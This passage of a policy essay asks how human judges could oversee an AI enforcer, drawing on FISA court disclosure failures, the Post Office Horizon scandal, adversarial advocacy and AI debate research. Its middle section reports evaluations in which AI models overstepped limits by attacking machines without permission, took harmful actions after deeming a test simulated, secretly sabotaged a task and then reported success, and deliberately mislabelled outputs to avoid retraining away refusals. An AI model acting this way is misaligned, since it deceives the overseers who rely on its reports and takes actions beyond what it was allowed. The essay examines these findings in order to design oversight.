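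Norris defends the tool by saying that a human remains "in the loop" and nobody can use it to decide a claim. Alsherif and Deen reply that it still determines what the official reads before deciding. Both points can be true. If the error rate is still 9% and no specialist now checks the summaries first, about 90 of every 1,000 cases will reach an official with a faulty summary. The applicant is most likely to notice an omission, just as the woman at the gate would be quickest to notice that the enforcer had left out the flood.

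### How people read an agent's account

Much therefore depends on whether readers check the AI's account. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who regularly used coding agents. Most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning while it worked. Afterwards, many treated the agent's plan as a faithful description of what it had done, or skimmed its summary of the changes. One developer was satisfied when the work matched the agent's stated reasons for it, which mostly tests whether the agent is consistent with itself.

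The developers were especially trusting when they lacked expertise. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said that the lines "looked legit". Another ran the same request through two agents and felt more confident if the agents agreed, although, as Goldman's argument implies, agreement is weak evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

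Other developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line of code for important systems, because colleagues would later ask exactly how it worked. Judges might also read more carefully if they had to explain their findings to the settlement.

The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, with older agents and mostly small tasks. Twelve of the developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. But the developers were experienced users and could open the code whenever they wanted. The settlement's judges would find almost every case unfamiliar, and could not inspect evidence the enforcer had not kept. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

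### Honest error, self-serving reasoning and falsification

The summary's claim that the woman was "prevented from leaving" could be false for different reasons. The enforcer might have made an honest error, perhaps because it never received the notice about the flood. It might have seen the notice and explained it away because it had already decided that the settlement was holding people. Or it might have recognized that she was free to leave and written the opposite.

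Honest error is common and needs little explanation. Nothing in the asylum pilots suggests that the tool had a reason to get a case wrong. Claude's first mistake was also fairly innocent, since its prompt stated that there was no internet access. The case of the early version of Opus 4.6 is less clear. It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but a fault in the test software prevented it from ending the task. It tried seven more times. It also mistook other people's machines for part of the exercise, and never considered in its reasoning whether it had permission to attack them.

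Self-serving reasoning favors the task a model is pursuing, whether or not the model has interests of its own. Mythos 5 is the best-documented case. There is good evidence that its reading of the situation was biased, and much weaker evidence that it knew on some level that the reading was wrong. The cause is also uncertain, but Anthropic suggests that its models may be quick to assume they are in a simulation because many of Claude's training tasks take place in one.

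Newer models do better but still have the problem. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took these actions only after saying that the environment was simulated, which was true in that test.

**Deliberate falsification** is the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence that the model had recognized the truth. The clearest examples come from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a research job they might object to on ethical grounds. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment, considered whether to mention this in its report, and then reported success. It confessed when the project leader asked whether the report had left out any changes. Gemini intervened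 secretly in 11 of 20 runs. Only one of the 11 other models did so, and only once.

In a separate experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked AI models to label whether another model had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always "no", because the other model had refused on ethical grounds. When the researchers said that a "no" would be used to train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of its responses. When they reversed the consequence, so that a "yes" would discourage refusals, the figure fell to 17%. In some cases the model wrote the correct answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

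The researchers were looking for failures and chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so these rates don't show how often models falsify things in ordinary work. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Other companies' models mislabelled far less often in the same set-up, though they might have done so more often with a different moral issue.

The labelling experiment is uncomfortably close to the enforcer's position. Like Guerrero's lung doctor, the enforcer might have to report facts that hurt its cause, such as ones that lead judges to reconnect a settlement it regards as a prison. Letting it decline would help, but might not be enough. When Lynch and colleagues let the models refuse to choose a label, Mythos Preview's wrong answers fell to 4%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a wrong one 27% of the time. Mythos Preview also mislabelled 28% of cases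 when the researchers didn't mention any consequences, so leaving them out wasn't a complete solution either.

Judges would need to respond differently to each kind of falsehood. An enforcer that had made an honest error might correct it when shown the flood notice. If it had reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion, a fresh copy given the film and the notice but not the case history might read them correctly. A fresh copy would be less likely to help against falsification, because it would probably have the same reason to lie. A precise question might expose the falsification, as it did with Gemini, but the judges would have to know enough to ask it.

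They could not tell from the false sentence alone which kind they were dealing with. Anthropic made some progress with its own models because it had full transcripts of what they had done and could rerun them as often as it liked. The settlement's judges would have neither advantage unless someone was required to provide it.

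## Duties to disclose, and who must prove the system worked

A law could require an enforcer's operators to give judges the same access that Anthropic's researchers had, and to disclose any information that counts against the enforcer. Economic theory suggests that in some conditions judges would not need such a law, because they could infer from an enforcer's silence that it was hiding something unfavorable, but those conditions are hard to meet. A secret American court and England's ordinary criminal courts both relied on one side to disclose what it knew, and in both cases that side left out crucial facts.

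### Why silence can be informative

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider a decision maker who must learn the facts from someone with a stake in the decision. The interested party can be vague or say nothing, but it cannot lie, because the decision maker can verify any statement it makes. She assumes that whatever the party leaves out is as bad for its case as possible.

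Suppose the settlement's judges know that the enforcer counted how many families left freely last month, and that every count from zero to four is equally likely. A low count helps the enforcer. If it never disclosed the count, the judges would guess the average, two, so an enforcer with a count of zero or one would do better to disclose it. Silence would then mean two, three or four, which average three, so an enforcer with a count of two would disclose it as well. Silence would now mean three or four, and an enforcer with a count of three would disclose it rather than have the judges guess 3.5. Only an enforcer with a count of four would stay silent, so the judges can infer from silence that the count is four.

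In what economists call unraveling, the judges learn the truth from an enforcer that would prefer to hide it, even though nobody orders it to disclose anything. This works only if the judges know that a count exists, can check it, and know which outcome the enforcer favors.

Judges must also be suspicious enough when an enforcer withholds evidence. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a similar game with a secret number from one to five. Senders earned more when receivers guessed high, so they showed high numbers and often hid lower ones. This worked because many receivers guessed too high when shown nothing. Receivers became more sceptical if they learned the true number after each round, but judges who review an enforcer would seldom get that feedback.

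### When the judges don't know whether a film exists

The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling can stop if the audience can't distinguish a party with nothing to show from a party that is hiding something.

Take 100 cases in which the enforcer cut off a settlement, and suppose that it acted lawfully in 80 of them. In half of the cases, lawful and unlawful alike, it has a film that would settle the matter. It shows the film when this helps and otherwise tells the judges that it has none. The judges then see 40 films, all from lawful cases. In the other 60 cases they see nothing:

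- 40 lawful actions for which no film exists
- 10 unlawful actions for which no film exists
- 10 unlawful actions for which the enforcer is hiding the film

When the enforcer shows nothing, there is still a 67% chance that it acted lawfully, so judges who decide on the balance of probabilities uphold all 100 actions. In ten of these cases, the enforcer has footage that would have changed their minds.

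If a film exists with probability q, the chance of lawfulness after silence is

0.8(1 − q) ÷ (0.8(1 − q) + 0.2).

The probability that an action was lawful, given that the judges saw no film, falls below one half only when q, the share of cases in which a film exists, exceeds 75%. If q were 90%, the probability would be 29%, and the judges would reverse every action for which they saw no film. That would include all 20 unlawful actions, but also eight lawful ones that had never been filmed.

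With a reliable list of the enforcer's cameras and recordings, the judges could reverse the ten actions for which the enforcer refused to show a film, without penalizing it for films it never had. They could infer from the refusal what the films showed. But they would still uphold the ten unlawful actions that nobody filmed. An enforcer that wants its actions upheld would therefore have a reason to install fewer cameras or delete recordings early, so a duty to disclose works badly without a duty to record and preserve.

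### A court that usually hears only the government

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may wiretap people in the United States whom it suspects of working for a foreign power. Telling the target would defeat the purpose, so usually only the government appears, although since 2015 outside lawyers have been able to argue in some cases. When the government's lawyers appear unopposed, the court relies on their duty of candour, which requires them to tell the judge all the material facts, including those that hurt the government's case. The court's rules also require the government to correct any material misstatement or omission as soon as it discovers one.

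In 2013, the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told *The Washington Post* that the court was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" it received, and that it couldn't investigate noncompliance itself. Four years earlier, he had learned that the National Security Agency was comparing each day's new phone records with a list of 17,835 numbers. The government had told the court that the numbers met a legal standard of suspicion, but only 1,935 of them did. The Justice Department reported the problem itself, so the duty of candour had some effect, but by then the court had been receiving inaccurate descriptions for more than two years.

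The best-known failure concerns Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI obtained four successive orders to monitor him in 2016 and 2017. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. In one especially serious omission, the FBI presented Page's contacts with Russian intelligence officers as suspicious without disclosing that he had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013. He had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian officers, including one that the FBI cited against him.

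The other agency had explained this to the FBI before the first application. When a Justice Department lawyer asked about it, an FBI agent replied that the relationship was out of date. When the question came up again in 2017, an FBI lawyer altered an email to describe Page as "not a source". He later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The inspector general found no documents or testimony showing that the agents had left information out on purpose, but did not find their explanations satisfactory.

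Rosemary Collyer, then presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), wrote that when FBI staff mislead the Justice Department's lawyers, "they equally mislead the FISC". The lawyers owed the court candour but didn't have the facts. An AI enforcer that owed the same duty would be better placed in one way, because it would also hold the evidence. But it couldn't lose a law licence or go to prison for misleading the court.

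### Why checking the facts can't find what is missing

The inspector general then checked whether other applications had similar problems. Since 2001, FBI agents have had to keep a file for each application with a document to support every factual statement. The auditors chose 29 applications from eight field offices and compared them with their files.

The preliminary results, in March 2020, showed that the FBI could not find the files for four of the applications. The other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or statements without proper support, with an average of about 20 per application. The final report, in September 2021, counted more than 400 failures to follow the procedure across the 29 applications. But the FBI found evidence elsewhere that many of the unsupported statements were true. The government reported 209 errors to the court and considered four of them material.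 The FBI also reviewed its files for more than 7,000 applications and found that at least 179 files were missing, destroyed or incomplete.

The auditors found four material errors in 29 applications, but the audit was not designed to find omissions. They started with a sentence in the application and looked for a document that supported it. An application could pass this check and still leave out a fact that would have changed the judge's mind. In Page's case, the check would not have led the auditors to the message about his work with the other agency, because the application never mentioned it.

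To find an omission, a reviewer has to go through everything the FBI had and decide what the judge should have been shown. The inspector general's team did this for the Page applications, reviewing more than a million documents and interviewing over 100 people. In 2020, the Justice Department told the court that it would begin "completeness reviews" of some applications, which have the same aim on a smaller scale.

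A rule that every sentence in the enforcer's summary must cite a record would therefore let a judge catch the change from "turned back" to "prevented from leaving". But no citation would lead the judge to the notice about the flooded road.

### The Post Office and its own computer

Subpostmasters run local British post offices under contracts that made them responsible for missing money. From about 2000, most kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed that a branch should have had more cash than it did, the Post Office could demand the difference and investigate the subpostmaster. It could also bring a private prosecution, which any organization can do in England and Wales. The Post Office was therefore the alleged victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor, and much of its evidence came from its own system. Defendants still had much more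 protection than the settlement offers, because the courts were independent of the Post Office and defendants could have lawyers.

English law once required the prosecution to show that such a system worked. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, reproduced in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), made a statement in a computer-produced document inadmissible unless two things were shown. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The second was that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault could not have affected the document.

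In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had wanted the repeal because prosecutions might fail merely for not meeting the section's technical requirements. The repeal took effect in 2000. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the computer may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it wasn't.

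In theory, this is a light burden for a defendant, but a subpostmaster had almost no way to meet it. She could see only that the total didn't match the cash in her safe, as it would after a theft. The evidence that could have distinguished a software fault from a theft was in Fujitsu's error records. The Law Commission had thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or the result of bad data entry. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the Commission's conclusions incorrect. Horizon's faults were often hard to notice and not caused by data entry.

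The Post Office resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors, even in the civil case that eventually exposed the scandal. Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, but the Post Office denied this for years. In 2013, one of the Post Office's own barristers warned that an important Fujitsu witness had known about bugs and failed to tell the courts. The convicted subpostmasters did not see the barrister's advice until 2020.

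Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in October 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for information about Horizon's faults. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that had produced false figures in dozens of branches. They wrote in their notes that it could affect "ongoing legal cases", but nobody told her lawyers about it. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

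Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Convictions rose from about eight a year to more than 50. Anyone who saw these totals alone might have asked why convictions rose so sharply when the new software arrived. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the convictions in May 2024.

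### Was the presumption to blame?

There are good reasons to doubt that the presumption caused the scandal. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the government believes the wrongful convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading the court.

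Section 69 was also a weaker protection than it sounds. In 1993, the House of Lords allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's computerized tills, although she was no computer expert. If section 69 had survived, a Fujitsu employee could have signed a statement that Horizon was working. Even after the repeal, a Fujitsu witness in the 2019 civil case used almost the exact wording of the section, and the judge found that the company had a standard text for such statements.

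A presumption can affect a trial without anyone mentioning it, because people rarely ask for proof of what they already assume. In 2021, the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had in effect sought to "reverse the burden of proof". It had treated a shortfall in Horizon's figures as a real loss and left the accused to prove otherwise.

Both explanations seem partly right, and neither remedy is enough without the other. If the Post Office had only a duty to disclose, it could wait for a precise request, which a defendant who had never heard of the error log couldn't make. A burden of proof alone would let it submit a signed boilerplate statement. If it had needed to prove reliability with real evidence, it would have had to produce the log or explain why it couldn't.

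Evidence of reliability would also have to show how often the system is right when it reports wrongdoing, which can be far less often than it is right overall. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts each month. The software shows a false shortfall in one balance in 5,000, and one subpostmaster in 10,000 steals. Each month there will be two false shortfalls and one theft. The software is right 99.98% of the time, but two out of every three people it implicates are innocent. An enforcer that watched thousands of peaceful settlements could have the same problem, so its judges would need to know how often it was right when it reported a captive.

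### Reform in late 2026

The British government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. On its web page, the Ministry of Justice still promises a summary of the responses "in due course".

In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back something close to section 69. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, accepted that the presumption can create "an enormous obstacle for defendants", but thought the amendment was so broad that it could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. It would have covered text messages and medical records as well as accounting software.

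A narrower version of the amendment, proposed in March, would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a longstanding campaigner for the subpostmasters, said the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He also quoted from her letter describing stricter requirements in other countries, such as Germany, where a system must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on its output. The sponsors withdrew the amendment, according to Parallel Parliament, and the bill became law without it on 8 May.

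Changes to the rules have not removed the presumption, which survives more than two years after Parliament quashed the convictions. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for June contain no item on computer evidence. The committee did agree that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also part of the common law, so rules alone may not be able to remove it. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which came into force on 5 October, left the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged.

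American reformers have not done much better. A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would have required machine-generated evidence to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony, even if no expert presented it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) describes three years of work on whether existing rules could deal with AI evidence. But in May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule (Baker Botts, 2026). It scheduled an October symposium on whether such rules are necessary, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The officials are having trouble even defining AI. Ontario may move sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the text of the province's draft civil rules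 was due in November.

### Four duties for an AI enforcer

Lawmakers who set up an AI enforcer could avoid this slow repair by setting out its duties in advance. The theory and the two histories suggest four duties.

One duty is to preserve the raw data. From the moment the enforcer acted against a community, it would have to stop deleting anything connected with the case. It would also have to keep the exact version of the system that made the decision, so that the judges could have someone rerun it. If a record that should exist was missing, the judges would assume it favoured the community. They should do so even if the loss was accidental. Solicitors Journal mentions a bug in the English courts' software that caused evidence to disappear or appear lost, and people covered it up. Storing every resident's messages permanently would be oppressive, however, so routine deletion should probably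 continue until the enforcer acts. The judges would then lose some older messages, perhaps including the woman's message to her sister.

The enforcer should also list what it left out. English prosecutors already have to prepare a schedule of the relevant material that they don't plan to use. An enforcer's list could cover its cameras and their positions, the types of record it held, what it had deleted, and every search it ran, including those that weakened its case. A list of two million records might take only a few pages if it grouped them by type and date. The settlement's judges would learn from it that the jetty had no camera. The enforcer should have to file the list of cameras before any dispute arose, when it couldn't know which gaps would help it.

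A third duty is to disclose contrary evidence. Since 1996, English prosecutors have had to disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the accused. But the prosecution applies this test itself, so an enforcer that had explained away the flood notice when deciding to act might do the same when deciding what to disclose. It would be safer to add a mechanical rule, such as requiring the enforcer to hand over every record from that week that mentions the gate, the road or the woman. This would produce some irrelevant material, but the enforcer wouldn't have to recognize that the flood notice was important.

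The enforcer's operators should have to prove that it is reliable before judges rely on its findings. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, argue for shifting the burden of proof this way for software evidence, including evidence from opaque AI systems. The proof should cover the version in use and the type of finding in question, and it should include the log of known errors, not just an assurance that the system was working properly.

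If the proof failed, the judges could start by ordering the enforcer to restore the settlement's outside links while the case continued, rather than reversing the action at once. This would do little harm if the enforcer was wrong, and even if it was right, the links would let residents say so.

A breach of the other duties should also have consequences within the case, not just lead to a reprimand afterwards. The 2026 rules contain a useful precedent in a note about applications for a summons, which starts a prosecution. According to the note, a court may have to refuse the summons if the prosecutor "fails to disclose all the information that is material" to the decision.

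### Too much material

Baroness Levitt's worry about volume would apply even more strongly to an enforcer that produced thousands of cases. In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, Thimbleby, a critic of the presumption, acknowledges that it speeds up litigation by avoiding technical examination.

Much of this cost is avoidable. The operators could prove a version's reliability once and reuse the proof in every case where it applied. The Ministry of Justice also suggests separating evidence that software generates from evidence that a device merely records. Film from the gate would be recorded evidence and need little proof, whereas the enforcer's conclusion that the woman was "prevented from leaving" would need a lot. The line isn't always clear, since the ministry counts breathalyser readouts as recorded evidence even though software calculates them. Levitt saw a stronger case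 for reform where a conviction depends solely or mainly on a computer's evidence, as it would in nearly all of an enforcer's cases.

The March amendment would have saved effort by requiring proof that the system worked only when somebody challenged the evidence. This makes sense for a defendant with a lawyer, but residents of a settlement can't challenge evidence if the enforcer has cut their communication links. Judges would have to treat the evidence as challenged until the residents could speak for themselves.

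An enforcer could also meet its duty to disclose by sending the judges all two million records, which would hide the flood notice about as well as leaving it out. The list and the duty to point out contrary evidence are partly meant to prevent this. British investigators are turning to AI to help them handle large volumes of evidence. The Home Office's *Update on the Government Response to Part One of the Independent Review* (2026) promises tools that will manage digital material in criminal cases, and the UK government's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* forecasts that a new national centre for police AI will free up six million hours of police time a year by 2028. But if the enforcer supplied the search tool, the judges would again be depending on the enforcer.

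### Secrecy

Some evidence is sensitive. If a settlement really was holding captives, it could see from a list of the enforcer's cameras which exits nobody was watching. The records would contain residents' private messages, and the developer might regard the details of its system as trade secrets.

But secrecy is a poor excuse for keeping anything from judges, because telling a judge is different from telling the public. The judges of the surveillance court could see classified material, and secrecy was not why nobody told them about Page's work for the other agency. English judges can also examine sensitive material in private and decide whether the defence should have it.

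This is a better reason for keeping some things from the settlement, but secrecy has a drawback. The judges could read on the list that the jetty had no camera and not realize that this matters. A resident would know that most people leave by boat. Keeping the list from residents would exclude the people most likely to see why a gap matters.

### Who would notice a breach?

When a party successfully hides evidence it had a duty to disclose, the judge sees no sign of the breach. During the March debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how people harmed by a computer error could make their case "without having proper access to the system" that produced the evidence. Lord Beamish said that when he first raised problems with Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon, the Post Office told him it had no information on the program. Campaigners had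 to piece the details together themselves, and the Post Office then opposed the first appeal.

Requiring proof that the system worked helps because the accused no longer has to find the fault. But someone still has to judge whether the proof is sound. NACDL (2026), an American association of criminal defence lawyers, points out that a witness who merely operates an AI system may know little about how developers built and tested it. The defence then usually has to expose the system's weaknesses, and may need data scientists and developers to testify. The settlement would have no such experts unless the framework paid for them.

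Penalties could discourage concealment even if most breaches went unnoticed. Suppose an inspector with full access to the enforcer's data examined one in 20 cases, chosen at random, and found any record that had been hidden. To deter concealment, the penalty would have to be at least 20 times what the enforcer's operators gained by hiding the record. For a developer, losing its contract might be a large enough penalty. But the enforcer itself might hide evidence because of a fault its developer didn't know about, and the threat of a penalty would not prevent this. Inspections would still be useful for showing how often the duty to disclose was breached.

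## Adversarial presentation before human judges

The basic case for adversarial presentation is that when two parties want opposite verdicts, each has a motive to notice what the other left out. An enforcer that has already decided that a settlement is holding captives has little reason to look for innocent explanations, but a lawyer for the settlement has a strong reason to find them. The judges can then learn about omissions from the parties instead of having to investigate themselves.

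### Why two partisans might search harder than one neutral investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that a pair of partisans can serve judges better than one neutral investigator, because it is hard to motivate one person to look for both sides of a case. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model in *Advocates*.

In the model, a decision maker can move in one of two opposite directions or leave things as they are. Evidence may exist for either direction, but somebody has to work to find it. If she gets evidence for only one direction, she moves that way. If she gets evidence for both or neither, she leaves things as they are. Nobody can prove how hard an investigator searched, so she pays investigators according to the decision.

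Suppose that searching for evidence on one side takes $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. A neutral investigator gets a bonus if his findings move the decision away from the status quo in either direction. If he searches one side, he has a 40% chance of the bonus. If he searches both, his chance is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%, because the findings cancel out when both searches succeed. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12,500 to make it worth another $1,000 of effort. The decision maker would then pay $6,000 on average for $2,000 worth of work. Paying him for the status quo wouldn't help, since he could earn that by doing nothing. If each search succeeded half the time or more, the second one wouldn't improve his chances, so no bonus would be large enough to make him search both sides.

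Two advocates don't have this problem. Each searches for evidence for one side and earns a bonus only if the decision favors that side. This happens when she finds something and her opponent doesn't, which is 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). A bonus of about $4,170 is enough to cover her effort, so the decision maker pays $2,000 on average for both searches.

An AI enforcer's training could have an effect similar to a bonus. If its developers rewarded it for reaching clear conclusions, and it had already found the film of the woman turning back at the gate, finding the flood notice could only make its conclusion less clear. A second system rewarded for finding innocent explanations would look for the notice first.

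Other economists find further advantages. Milgrom and Roberts showed that a suspicious judge can learn from one party's silence. As Beniers and colleagues point out, they also found that parties with conflicting interests help a judge who isn't suspicious enough, because one party will often want to show her what another would hide. Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, find that parties who can distort evidence at some cost to themselves each distort less when both testify than when one testifies alone. In Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, two opposing parties are better than an investigating arbitrator even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are.

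Theoretical results are mixed. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) weighs the parties' better information against an ideal investigator's neutrality and finds that neither the adversarial nor the inquisitorial system is always better.

### When the argument for advocates fails

Dewatripont and Tirole's result depends on assumptions that an AI enforcer might not meet, including that nobody can forge or conceal evidence. Concealment doesn't arise in the model because searching takes effort, so people look only for evidence they would want to show. But an enforcer's cameras run all day and pick up unhelpful evidence without anyone looking for it.

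The model also gives both advocates the same chance of finding new evidence. If every camera belongs to the enforcer and the settlement's advocate can't visit, her chance may be close to zero. The judges would then hear both advocates argue from the enforcer's evidence.

Beniers and colleagues show that if one side finds evidence early, the other may stop searching, because it can then achieve at most a draw, which earns no reward. They propose letting the sides search in turn and rewarding the second advocate for restoring the status quo if the first has found something. This takes longer or leaves less time for each search, but it would suit the settlement's case, in which the enforcer has already presented its evidence. The settlement's advocate should count as successful if she shows that the evidence of captivity is too weak to act on, even if she can't prove that everyone there is free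 to leave.

### Outside lawyers in a secret court

Courts have had to adapt the adversarial model to cases where the affected person is absent. In 2002, the court that hears appeals from the US surveillance court met for the first time in its 24-year history. Twelve senior government lawyers attended, and nobody appeared against them. *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Chin, 2021) recounts that one of the judges called the proceeding strange and said that a reader of the transcript might think the government's adversary was the lower court.

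In 2015, Congress set up a panel of five outside lawyers with security clearances whom the surveillance court could call on in some cases. These lawyers, known as amici curiae ("friends of the court"), work part-time and argue for privacy and civil liberties in general. They don't represent the person under surveillance, who normally doesn't know the case exists.

The applications to monitor Carter Page left out his work with another agency. They didn't fit any of the categories for which Congress intended amici, and four different judges approved them after hearing only from the government. An amicus might have helped, but only if she could have seen the FBI's files. With only the applications, she would have had no more reason than the judges to ask about the other agency.

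Chin interviewed six current and former amici, two former judges of the court and three former senior government lawyers. He found that the amici hadn't seriously delayed intelligence collection, but that their effect on privacy and civil liberties seemed limited. He doubts small reforms would change this, and proposes a permanent special advocate who would oppose the government in court and audit applications after the court approved them.

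Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told a Senate committee that the amici have limited effect because the court still leaves them out of too many important cases. She added that when they do take part, they don't get enough access to the underlying material and have no way to secure an appeal if the government wins. Goitein campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, but her account fits what Chin heard from people who had worked in the system.

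A 2024 law created a presumption that the amici would take part in the court's yearly review of Section 702, a programme that collects foreigners' communications from American companies, but it restricted them to the issues that the court identifies. It also required the court to choose people with expertise in both intelligence collection and civil liberties wherever practicable, which Goitein says favours former government officials. The expertise requirement has some merit, since a lawyer who doesn't know how an agency works may not know which documents to ask for.

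The limit on issues is harder to defend where judges depend on one side for their facts, because those judges can only raise issues they know about. If the settlement's judges asked an advocate to address only whether the film from the gate was authentic, she couldn't bring up the jetty.

Goitein wants Congress to repeal both restrictions and adopt the Lee-Welch amendment. The Senate passed an earlier version by 77 votes to 19 in 2020, but the bill it belonged to failed. The amendment would bring amici into cases that involve politicians, journalists, or religious or political organizations. It would also give amici access to evidence the government holds that helps the target, and let them ask the court to refer a question for appeal.

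Representative Ted Lieu introduced a broader bill on 2 April 2026. According to congress.wiki, a site that summarizes legislation, it would require an amicus for every application and create a Justice Department office to review applications and challenge some of them. Agencies would have to hand over the available evidence from investigations of Americans. Challengers could use that evidence, but the new office would belong to the same department whose lawyers present the government's case. The site lists no further progress on the bill.

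Goitein had hoped that Congress would adopt her changes when it renewed Section 702. Instead, the law lapsed on 12 June, though collection continues under a one-year approval the court gave in March. As of 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), it was still undecided whether the annual defence bill would include a renewal.

### British special advocates

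A British special advocate has a more personal role than an American amicus, because she acts in the interests of a particular person. Parliament created the role in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security, and later extended it to other proceedings, including some civil claims. The special advocate is a barrister with a security clearance who sees the secret evidence and challenges it in closed hearings that the person and their own lawyers can't attend.

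She may talk to the person freely before she sees the secret evidence, but afterwards she generally needs permission to communicate with them about the case. So once she knows what to ask, she generally can't freely question the person best able to answer.

In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that this arrangement can be fair only if the person knows enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. It gave the example of an allegation that someone attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. The accused could offer an alibi without seeing the evidence behind the allegation. A vaguer allegation would leave them with nothing specific to answer.

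The settlement's judges could apply the same idea by telling the residents that, according to the enforcer, a woman was prevented from leaving through the main gate on a certain morning. This wouldn't reveal where any hidden cameras are, but it would probably be enough for somebody to mention the flooded road.

### Debate and consultancy between AI systems

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar idea, which AI researchers have been testing since. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope that a lie is easier to refute than to tell convincingly, which would give the debater with the true answer an advantage. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues alone for an answer that may be right or wrong. An AI enforcer that briefs its own judges is acting as a consultant.

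Some of the best early results came from reading tests. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked questions about texts that the judge couldn't see. Debate worked better than consultancy, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), Reedi, Gaven and colleagues describe this design, in which both debaters read the source and the judge sees only their arguments.

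Debate helps less when the judge can also read the text, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes in its review of this work. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) covered tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains over consultancy. In the tasks with no hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

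So part of debate's early success probably came from telling judges facts they didn't have. The settlement's judges also lack facts, so debate could help them if the advocate has those facts. In the reading tests, the honest debater had the same text as her opponent and could point to any passage the opponent had ignored, but the settlement's advocate might have only the evidence that the enforcer chose to keep.

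### What 507 human judgments showed

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both procedures on people who started with their own beliefs. It analysed 507 human judgments from five experiments with paid online volunteers. The questions came from ten areas of science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing. For each area, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false.

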